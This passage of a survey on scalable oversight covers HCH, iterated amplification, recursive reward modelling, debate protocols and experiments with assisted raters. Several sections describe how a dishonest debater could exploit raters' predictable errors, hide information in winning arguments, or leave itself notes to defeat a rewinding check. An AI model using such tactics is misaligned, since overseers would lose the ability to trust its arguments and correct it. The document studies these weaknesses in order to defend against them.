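Hugh and six copies took part, and only Hugh at the top knew the original question. Two copies checked the same factorisation because neither knew about the other. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver notes that a large tree might prove the same intermediate result thousands of times. Vaniver adds that the tree does no work if every copy passes his question on unchanged. So the copies have to ask simpler questions than they received, and a copy who is stuck can report that he made no progress.

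Christiano's main claim for HCH is that it is easy to specify precisely. The definition mentions only a person and the questions he asks, so nobody has to define wisdom or rationality. Christiano considered it the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems. Yudkowsky rejects the larger plan built on this idea, but in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) he writes that an exact imitation of a person has the same values as that person, while a system trained to win the person's approval may not. Developers could try to approximate HCH with methods such as iterated amplification, which trains a model in rounds to imitate a person helped by the previous model.

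These advantages rest on several assumptions. Hard questions must split into parts that a person can handle in the time allowed, an idea known as factored cognition. Hugh must notice when a question is beyond him and stay careful in a strange job. The chains of questions must end. Any system a developer builds must be close enough to the ideal to keep its good properties. Christiano acknowledges that two of his hopes are in tension, since a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

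### Long insights in short working days

Yudkowsky doubts that factored cognition can work when each participant has only a day. The time is limited because developers could not collect enough training examples if every participant needed a month. He imagines participants who know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day, and asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. He chose it because no simple metaphor explains it well enough to somebody who doesn't know calculus. No participant would have time to understand it, so the tree of participants would have to invent something that none of them understood.

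If it managed to, Yudkowsky sees another problem, because people's good intentions can guide only what they understand. He compares the tree to kind people who each carry out one step of a computer program without knowing what it does. Their kindness has no influence on whether the program does harm. He also warns that a tree might end up searching for the messages its members approve of most, and so find messages that manipulate them.

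Christiano replies that combining good people doesn't guarantee a good system, but that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he plans to combine participants in ways that avoid these. He agrees that the plan fails if the tree can become more capable only through such optimisation. He also suspects that the underlying disagreement is about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and proposes testing this on simple tasks.

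In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, a reader called cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and may ask ten questions. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass one another pointers to longer material, but he said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. The total amount of labour doesn't show that the tree could succeed if each person starts from the same knowledge and the messages are too short to carry what the previous person understood.

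### Errors that every copy shares

Every participant is a copy of Hugh, so a mistake he makes reliably will recur wherever the same question arises. Careless slips are easier to correct. Suppose an answer needs 111 steps, one for each person in a three-level tree where everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions. If each person independently slips 1% of the time, all the steps are right only 33% of the time. If three copies do each step and the majority decides, this rises to about 97%. Repeating steps doesn't help when Hugh misunderstands a rule of probability, because every copy misunderstands it too.

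cousin_it raises a more alarming possibility, an answer that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer. Hugh would get it from his copy, believe it and pass it on. If every copy does this, the result satisfies the definition, since each copy is answering just as Hugh would after consulting the machine. Several such stable patterns might exist, and an approximation of HCH could settle on the wrong one.

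Christiano accepts that HCH has no unique answer when the chains of questions can go on forever. He would not rely on a training method alone to find the good solution, so somebody would have to rule out the bad ones. Limiting the number of levels, or requiring each question to be simpler than the one before, removes this ambiguity. Hugh at the bottom of the tree has nobody to consult, so he cannot receive a contagious answer. He could still invent one, and he would still have his own misconceptions. Choosing a more careful Hugh makes both less likely, but the recursion does not correct his mistakes.

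### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A more modest approach replaces the ideal judgment with one that real people can reach. In 2018 Owain Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict what people would conclude after thinking for longer.

Suppose a rater reads that a city's crime rate doubled in a year. After 30 seconds, the rater thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true. After an hour with the city's statistics, the rater lowers that to 20%. A developer collects 10,000 quick judgments of such claims and also pays for an hour's research on 300 of them. This takes about 383 hours, while researching every claim would take 10,000 hours. From the 300 pairs, a model can learn that people's confidence in striking statistics usually falls on reflection. It can then estimate what raters would have thought of the other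 9,700 claims after an hour's research.

The developer can hold back some of the slow judgments and compare them with the model's predictions. This comparison isn't possible with HCH, because nobody has an answer from an unlimited tree of people. Christiano similarly distinguishes predicting HCH itself from a more practical system, in which a model predicts what a person would say after consulting that same model. He expects the practical version to predict less accurately but be easier to build.

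Slow judgments are still limited by what humans can check. With an hour, raters can correct a careless first impression, but they can't recover a deleted log, and most can't check an advanced proof. Levy and colleagues found that raters who spent longer on their questions about AI reasoning did no better. A model trained on thirty-second and one-hour judgments also has no data on what people would think after a year, so it can only extrapolate.

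### Predicted agreement and the contradiction test

Predictions of raters' judgments can also score whole arguments. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scheme in which an AI system breaks an argument into many small pieces, each either an assumption or a single step from assumptions to a conclusion. Raters would judge the pieces separately, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about. For an argument about P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science, they would only have to judge whether a particular line follows from the lines before it.

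In practice, a model would predict the raters' verdicts, and a scoring rule would combine the predictions. The rule could give extra weight to raters who are hard to fool. The developer could identify them by predicting how easily each person would accept inconsistent claims. The rule could also restrict the kinds of argument AI systems may use. The post compares this to magicians setting rules for other magicians, such as a ban on cards.

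To test a scoring rule, the developer asks AI systems for the strongest possible arguments for and against a claim. If both get high scores, the rule has what the post calls "wiggle room", and a high score is no reason to believe an argument's conclusion. The developer doesn't need to know which side is right, so the test works even on questions that nobody can check.

Suppose raters judge arguments about a fair coin that has just landed heads five times. Many people think tails is now more likely, and many also accept that past flips don't affect the next one. If the raters hold both beliefs, an AI system can write a high-scoring argument that tails is more likely and another that it isn't, so the scoring rule fails the test. But if the raters are certain that tails is more likely and reject every argument to the contrary, only the false conclusion scores well, and the rule passes.

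A procedure that endorses contradictions is unsound, but one that avoids them may still be consistently wrong. The post acknowledges that low wiggle room doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. For example, a rule that gave high scores only to conclusions its designer liked would have no wiggle room. The post suggests letting AI systems propose scoring rules only within limits that people set, for instance by assembling them from approved parts, and then checking whether many different strict rules support the same conclusions. This would help catch a rigged rule, but it is weaker against a misconception that raters share, because all the rules rely on predictions of the same people's judgments.

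The test also depends on the AI systems trying equally hard on both sides. If a system could write a convincing argument for a falsehood but holds back, or if it never learns to write one in training, the rule will look sounder than it is. The post is about hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities, and it assumes they try to maximise their score on every request.

### What an idealised target settles

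If the target is what ideal raters would agree on, a question that actual raters cannot check still has an answer that doesn't depend on what they say. A developer can then call the raters' preference for a wrong date a mistake, because the same people would choose differently after an hour in a library. The definition also helps developers compare working conditions without an answer key, since three minutes with part of a passage is further from the ideal than an hour with all of it.

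The target still depends on which raters the developer idealises. The three psychiatrists who rated replies to mental-health messages held different standards for disclaimers, so a tree of copies of one might well disagree with a tree of copies of another, however large the trees were. Peirce was confident that all investigators would converge, which is more plausible for the date of a battle than for the right tone of a disclaimer. Where idealised raters would not converge, somebody has to choose among them, and HCH only makes that choice explicit.

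Nobody can observe the ideal verdict either, because a tree of a billion working days will never be run. The reward has to come from judgments that real raters give, a model's predictions of those judgments, or facts that a program can check. A reward based on real raters still favours a policy that copies their mistakes, so a developer who wants the ideal verdict has to move the training judgments closer to it, for instance by giving raters more time or AI assistants.

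## Strengthening raters over repeated rounds

A developer who gives raters AI assistants can also improve the assistants by training a model on the assisted judgments, letting the new model help the raters, and repeating. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge unaided. The best-known are iterated amplification, in which copies of a model help a person answer a question, and debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. Both methods rely on people being right about small questions, so their results depend heavily on whether people's small mistakes are corrected or compounded.

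### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person H who trains a question-answering model X. The person answers questions with the model's help, and the model learns to give the same answers without the person. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question and puts a fixed number of subquestions to X, one after another, seeing each answer before asking the next. H then answers the original question. The developer records every subquestion and answer.
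2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as H would.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The developer stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only what a person can answer alone. X learns those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that X can handle, and X learns the harder answers too. If everything goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H, which makes it a practical stand-in for HCH.

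Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask X which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. X can answer the cost question because it learned in earlier rounds to combine estimates of construction, maintenance and disruption. H then decides how much extra waiting time a cheaper design is worth. X gets no separate reward for good transport policy, so it has to learn H's values from the way H combines the answers.

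A variant in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a check on the model itself. Whenever the training target changes, the person and the current model together inspect the model being trained.

The 2018 paper tested the algorithm on five computing tasks with known answers, using a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items has been repeated up to 63 times. The program split 40 shuffles into two lots of 20, 20 into two lots of 10, and so on. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrated splits per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real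 questions.

### How small errors add up

Independent errors add up here as they do in a tree of copies of Hugh. If each subanswer is correct 99% of the time and H corrects none of the errors, ten subanswers are all correct about 90% of the time, and 100 are all correct about 37% of the time. For all 100 to be correct about 90% of the time, each would have to be correct 99.9% of the time.

The experiments showed a mild form of this. Each time a question needed one more level of splitting, the assisted answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because each assisted answer depended on several of those being right.

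H can stop some errors from spreading. In the task of finding the shortest route through a network, when X named the next point on the route, the program checked whether the network connected that point to the starting point. If it didn't, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. A person comparing transport designs could similarly notice that a cost estimate is ten times too low.

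If nobody catches an error, X learns it and gives it to H as a subanswer in later rounds. The method has no outside measure of success that could reveal the error.

### Rewarding assisted work and interpreting feedback

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a research direction that applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Raters judge a policy's work with the help of assistants that the developer trained earlier on narrower tasks. A rater judging a long contract might ask one assistant to list the payment terms and another to look for conflicting clauses. The developer trains a reward model on these judgments and then trains the policy to earn the reward. The policy can then assist raters on a harder task. Unlike X in iterated amplification, which copies the answers an assisted person gives, the policy looks for outputs that an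 assisted person approves, so it has an incentive to exploit whatever the assistants miss.

The researcher Abram Demski assumes that any piece of feedback may be wrong. In the forum post *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he proposes that a system should learn what its raters meant, and that raters should also judge how it interprets their feedback. In the first round, the system takes feedback literally. In later rounds, systems selected earlier judge the new candidates and may decide that a rating was a mistake. Raters can penalise a system for interpreting feedback badly, and also for failing to penalise other systems that do so.

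A system allowed to reinterpret feedback can also explain away a correct objection. Demski wants raters to keep the power to correct the system, and he admits that his practical version puts that power at serious risk. He compares it with iterated amplification, in which a person makes the decisions at every stage. That may be safer, but it limits the system to problems that people know how to break into parts.

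He also objects to his own selection step, called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of a set of options that people consider safe. If a share c of those options would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 1%, that is one in 10,000. After 100 rounds the limit on the total risk is about 1%, and after 10,000 rounds it guarantees nothing. Demski hopes that recognition of catastrophes would improve with each round, keeping the total risk very small, but he has no argument that it would.

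### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

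In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the first objection would have chosen wrongly. The debate continues until one side doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. The debaters don't have to list every consideration about beaches and weather, because strong opponents will follow the line of argument that decides the question. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

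They explain the potential of debate by comparison with complexity classes, which group yes-or-no questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly when given the right evidence. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

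A judge who can solve only problems in P can settle NP questions if one model supplies the evidence. If two models argue over enough rounds, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE. One such question is who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. The judge could not work this out alone, but can watch the two models play one game and count the score. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

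Alice claims that none of 1,024 steps is faulty, and Bob disputes this before a judge who has time to check one step. Alice vouches separately for the first 512 steps and the last 512, and Bob picks the half that he says contains a fault. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. If any step is faulty, Bob can win by always picking a half that contains a fault. If none is, the last step is sound and Alice wins.

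Bob could have named the faulty step at once in this case. Halving is necessary when no single item shows that the claim is false. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice says 170, Bob cannot refute her by pointing to any one number. But she must split her total between the numbers below 500, which include 95 primes, and those above, which include 73, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. If she says 95 and 75, Bob chooses the upper half and she has to split the 75. After about ten rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

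The judge doesn't have to read everything the debaters write, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for problems in PSPACE, the number of places the judge must look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number. The same holds if the judge may also use a prepared hint for each length of question.

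### Steps that raters misjudge

These results treat the judge's last answer as correct. If raters misjudge 1% of steps and all 1,024 of Alice's steps are sound, about ten will look faulty to raters, and the chance that none does is 0.003%. If Bob can predict which ones, he can steer the debate to one of them, and the raters will decide in his favour although Alice is right. A judge who checked one step at random would make this mistake only 1% of the time.

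If raters make mistakes at random, equally often on every step, Bob gains nothing by steering the debate toward particular steps. He needs errors he can predict, so debate is much more vulnerable to systematic errors than to random ones.

Irving and colleagues worried about a similar weakness, that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest majority votes, more weight for people who judge well, and better instructions and training. They think debate works when judges are above some level of skill, but they leave open whether people reach it.

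Debate is a shortcut for a much larger calculation in which raters would answer every small question and a fixed rule would combine their answers. If mistaken raters would make that calculation wrong, even a perfect debate will give the same wrong result. Most of the theory is about whether the shortcut matches the full calculation.

In 2025, researchers proposed a debate protocol whose rules account for raters' mistakes. It assumes that raters are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which. Bob, who attacks the claim, may mark up to that fraction of the questions. Whenever a marked question goes to the raters, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice, who defends the claim, can win only with an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the questions the raters get wrong.

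With ε at 1%, Bob can overturn ten of the 1,024 steps. He needs to overturn only one, so Alice always loses if she claims that none of the steps is faulty, even when she is right. She could win if she had eleven separate arguments of 93 steps each, any one of which would establish the conclusion, because Bob could overturn steps in at most ten of them. Many true claims presumably have no support of this kind, and the protocol would reject them.

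Bob cannot write a list covering every possible question, so the protocol saves a copy of his state at the start and asks the copy about each question as it comes up. Resetting the copy each time keeps its marking consistent. Checking a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many. The difficulty is that the copy must have worked out the raters' weak points in advance.

### One per cent of which questions?

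Raters' error rate depends on which questions they are asked. Raters who get 1% of ordinary questions wrong may have a completely different error rate on the questions that trained debaters bring them, because debaters may learn to ask strange questions that hardly ever come up in ordinary life. All of these strange questions could be among the 1% that raters get wrong, and then a 1% error rate on ordinary questions would give no protection.

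A developer can run the debates to see which questions trained debaters bring, but often can't describe the ordinary questions precisely. For either set of questions, it remains an assumption that raters are right about all but a fraction ε.

When the protocol appeared, a commenter asked how anybody could verify such a figure by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply offered two partial solutions. On some questions, a team with more expertise and time would give better answers than ordinary raters, so a developer could compare the two on a sample, though the team may share some of the raters' misconceptions. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. This gives the largest margin of safety that keeps debate useful, but it doesn't show that the margin is large enough.

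A second commenter suggested that even a small ε may let Bob mark too many questions. If Bob marks his questions after hearing the debate's topic, he can mark every question relevant to it, because those questions are a tiny share of all questions. An honest Alice would then lose whenever her case depended on what raters say.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could follow the fault down through ten rounds because he knew where it was. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out that an honest debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a dishonest argument that is easy to produce but that the opponent cannot efficiently refute.

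For example, suppose N is a 600-digit product of two primes with about 300 digits each. Alice claims that no number between 2 and the square root of N divides it. Bob knows she is wrong because he has run a quick test that shows N is not prime without finding a divisor, but he has no practical way to find the divisor. When she splits her claim into one for each half of the range, he can only guess which one is false, and he has to guess again in each of about a thousand rounds. His chance of ending on the divisor is roughly one in 10³⁰⁰.

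A judge could run the same test in this example, but has no such shortcut for a long argument about the safety of a medicine. The judge would see Bob fail to point out a mistake, just as if the argument were sound. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that debaters can solve anything.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers the more realistic case in which the honest debater has limited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win using a manageable number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. The protocols also allow for chance, as when different people would judge the same thing differently. One debater works through an agreed procedure and, at each step, states the probability of each result. The two debaters then draw a random number together to settle the result, so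 that neither can control it. If the opponent disputes a stated probability, the debate stops and the judge estimates the probability by asking the same question many times.

In the protocol as restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the judge takes 192d² · log₂ 100 samples in a dispute, where d is about 150 times K, which measures how strongly the outcome reacts to small changes in the probabilities. With K = 1, that is about 29 million human judgments of a single question. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than practice requires. A more basic limit is that the honest debater has to work through the whole procedure. If a question splits into a tree of subquestions, the debater has to work through the entire tree, which is usually far too large.

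### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to say which of them is false. Alice then picks a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that subclaim.

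Suppose Alice splits the range of possible divisors into 1,000 pieces and claims, for each piece, that it contains no divisor. Bob knows that one piece does contain a divisor, but not which one, so he gives each claim a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong, and her obfuscated argument fails.

An honest Alice can have trouble for the same reason. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give each a probability of 99.9%, which leaves room for doubt about the whole. Alice can object only that each probability should be 100%, and a judge can't detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol therefore has to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim.

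Li and colleagues name two further limitations. The guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, so the protocol may still fail on some. Bob's winning strategy may also depend in a complicated way on which lie Alice has chosen, which makes it harder to train debaters to find that strategy.

### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same stable problems and has neither limitation. In their example, an AI agent has done a social science study and claims that most of the 99 published papers on a method support its use. So that nobody has to read all 99, Alice lists the papers she says support the claim, and Bob picks one of them at random to check closely. His chance of picking one that Alice has misreported depends on how large a majority she claims.

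| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Number she must have misreported if the majority is in fact against her | Chance that Bob picks one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% |
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% |

If Alice claims a bare majority, one misreported paper could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore limits how sensitive an argument may be, measured by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds the limit. Roughly, Bob can sample subclaims so that he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever Alice's conclusion is false. ρ is about 4 when she claims two thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims a bare majority of 50.

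If the argument is within the limit, Alice must support the chosen subclaim with a new set of subclaims, and this repeats through d levels. A person then judges the last chosen subclaim. A false claim loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels of 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates, each with one human judgment, would expose a false claim 95% of the time. Checking every subclaim at the last level would take 970,299 judgments.

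Bob has to understand the argument only well enough to see which subclaims the conclusion depends on. He doesn't need to know where the mistake is. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. However, Alice must be able to find a stable argument and answer its subquestions correctly, and some true claims may have no stable argument.

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol can hardly be improved if debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, since any method would need about ρᵈ judgments to find a false subclaim. The claim "none of these 1,024 steps is faulty" has a sensitivity of 1,024, because one fault anywhere makes it false. Repeatedly halving the claim doesn't help, because each split has a sensitivity of 2, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If nobody knows where a fault might be, debating such a claim takes as many human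 judgments as checking it in full.

This theory also defines the final human judgment as correct. If raters misjudge 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice will lose about two of her 190 debates. She will lose at least one 85% of the time, so a rule that rejects her claim after a single loss will usually reject a true claim. A lying Alice may lose only three or four. A developer could allow a few losses, but would need many more debates to tell an honest Alice from a lying one.

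### Dispensing with the honest debater

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by using the developer's control over the computer on which the model runs. The developer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Because the model doesn't remember the first question when it answers the second, it can't adjust a false story to fit both.

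The method applies to calculations whose result would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers in them changed. The number of human answers the developer must collect grows with 1/ε, not with the size of the calculation. In the basic version, a cheating model succeeds at most a third of the time, and the developer can make this rate as low as they like by repeating the procedure. The guarantee fails if the model can leave notes for itself somewhere that the developer doesn't reset.

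Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier in the raters' role. For calculations that would consult the classifier between 256 and 67 million times, the checker consulted it about 76 times and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. But checking took less computing time than redoing the calculation only for calculations that needed about seven million consultations or more.

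The condition on the calculation also offers some protection against mistaken raters. If they are wrong on less than a fraction ε of the questions in a calculation, the result is what perfect raters would have produced. As in the 2025 protocol, someone still has to establish that fraction.

A judge can reach the correct verdict in a debate and still receive unrelated information from a debater. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can convey this information by choosing among arguments that win equally well.

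### Wrong verdicts during training

Most debate theory describes models that already know how their judge decides. In training, models have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, count how many wrong answers the models give before they learn the truth. After each debate, the models see only the verdict, not the correct answer.

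Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner makes when every verdict is right, and let k be the number of wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes. In learning from debate, they can cause a number proportional to k times d. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts can therefore cause on the order of 50 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues' best guarantee is an average of no more than 16kd mistakes, or 800 here. The figure of 50 comes from problems that they constructed to be hard, so it does not show how many mistakes to expect in a typical case.

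They also question whether the two models should be opponents. In one constructed problem, models that work together to find out what the judge accepts make at most one mistake, while models that compete can be wrong half the time indefinitely. How a developer scores the models matters too. If the responding model's score is the number of debates it loses in the worst case, every strategy scores the same, because in the worst case it faces only unanswerable arguments and loses every debate. It may then let a false answer stand. Leaving unanswerable arguments out of its score gives it a reason to attack the others. In another of their examples, this change reduced expected mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

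*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who checks the claims of a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. The person asks for details, checks them one at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough have passed. Each further check lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a true one.

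Suppose a false claim fails a correctly performed check at least 25% of the time, and the person performs 5% of checks wrongly. A false claim may then pass each check with a probability of up to 80%, so 14 checks are needed to bring its overall chance of acceptance below 5%. A true claim is guaranteed only a 49% chance of passing all 14. If the person performs just 1% of checks wrongly, 11 checks are enough, and a true claim's guaranteed chance of passing them all rises to 90%. Small checks that a tired reviewer can perform reliably are therefore valuable, even if each reveals little.

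The argument works only if someone can say how often a false claim would fail a check. This is easy for a conference timetable, since a person can pick one of its requirements at random and compare it with the booking records, but much harder for a medical recommendation. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, without human participants, one language model defended answers to hard exam questions and another checked them. Answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

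### Rewards from outcomes and forecasts

Amplification and debate give raters better help, but the reward still comes from what people judge to be right. The history of science suggests other sources of reward, since scientists have often arrived at truths that nobody could have checked beforehand. Peer review is the closest parallel to a reward model or a debate judge, and it has the same weakness because it depends on what experts judge to be right. In several fields, researchers under pressure to publish have searched their data until something looked significant, and other laboratories could not reproduce the results.

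Science also relies on outcomes. Whether an experiment matches a theory's prediction doesn't depend on what reviewers thought of the theory. A developer can reward a model when its code runs or its prediction comes true, and the argument from f and g doesn't apply to that reward. However, some outcomes take decades, and questions in philosophy may never have one. Rewarding outcomes also encourages a model to find the truth but not to explain it, much as a company may profit from a discovery it keeps secret.

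Markets partly solve the problem of delay because investors pay for a promising idea before anyone knows whether it will work, expecting to profit if it does. Similarly, a developer could train one model to forecast outcomes and reward a second model for arguments that change the forecasts. Say the forecaster gives a new medicine a 30% chance of succeeding in a two-year trial, and raises this to 60% after reading the second model's argument. The second model gets its reward right away. When the trial ends, the result shows whether the argument improved the forecast, and training on many such results teaches the forecaster which kinds of argument to rely on.

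A misleading argument can still earn a reward by fooling the forecaster, as it can by fooling a rater. But the forecaster keeps learning from results, while raters who never find out they were wrong will go on approving the same kind of argument.

It is unclear how much this helps with questions that never resolve. If no question in the system has an outcome, models rewarded based on one another's reactions could converge on any story they all accept, true or false. Settling a small share of the questions by experiment might prevent this, but the idea seems to be untested. The forecaster would also have to apply what it learned from medicines with trial results to questions like what the Roman shopkeeper ate for breakfast, where no result will correct it.

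## Experiments with assisted and repeated rating

The theory of debate and amplification describes what raters could achieve with help if they judged every small question correctly. Researchers have also given real raters help, or let them rate a second time, and measured whether the raters became more accurate.

### Revising the expert answer key

AI systems that search the web write long research reports, and one report may contain hundreds of claims drawn from many papers. Checking a single claim can take an expert hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts check such claims. They recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant field. The specialists chose the reports they felt most confident about and labeled 40 claims from each as supported by the literature, contradicted by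 it or inconclusive.

A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. The researchers made most of these by introducing an error into a real sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification, so they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The others were narrow claims that a language model and then a person had checked against the cited paper. Working alone, the experts judged 87 of 143 test claims correctly (60.8%).

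This is worse than it sounds, because 120 of the 143 contained a planted error. A rater who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time, so the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. (This counts contradicted and inconclusive claims alike as unsupported, as Huang and colleagues do when they score software.)

The researchers then let AI agents challenge the experts' answers, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. An agent checks each claim against the literature. Where it disagrees with the answer key, it submits its evidence and reasoning, and an expert compares these with the reasoning already on file. If the challenge is stronger, the expert changes the key. The researchers score the agent only after this review. Over three rounds with successively better agents, the experts' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

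Huang and colleagues also report how verdicts changed when experts saw an agent's answer. Their percentages match the first round of audits and correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Expert right after the audit | Expert wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

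The agent alone was right on 104 claims and the experts alone on 87. After the audit, the experts were right on 115, more than if they had copied the agent. The company's own account, Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, explains that an expert starting from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

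The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the agent had got wrong, because it reviews only claims on which they disagree. Such a mistake stays in the answer key until a better agent disagrees with it. The gain also combines the effect of the agents with that of a second look, since the same experts returned to the same reports and, as Huang and colleagues note, grew familiar with them. The hidden items measure how well experts find errors that researchers planted, and there are no independent answers for the other 478 claims in the test set.

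The first labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits to revise the key took only 34.5%, as the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost the same as auditing all of them.

However, using the revised key to rank fact-checking software is somewhat circular. Huang and colleagues' own agent scored 83.4% on it and the best rival scored 69.1%, but versions of their agent had made the challenges in the last two rounds. They acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a key to the style of the challengers and auditors, so they plan to have experts recheck the key whenever more than 5% of its verdicts have changed.

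### Research help and deference

Other kinds of help have done less for raters. In a 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that the people were catching the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and offered a simpler explanation for part of the gain, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

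Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model is right 70% of the time on both groups. The person alone scores 65% and the model 70%. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 79% without checking any of the model's answers. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to the model's 70% and the person catches no errors.

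The transcripts fit this account on the general-knowledge questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they hadn't asked the model anything. This pattern did not appear on a reading test with a five-minute limit, where people couldn't finish the text and so rarely knew the answer already.

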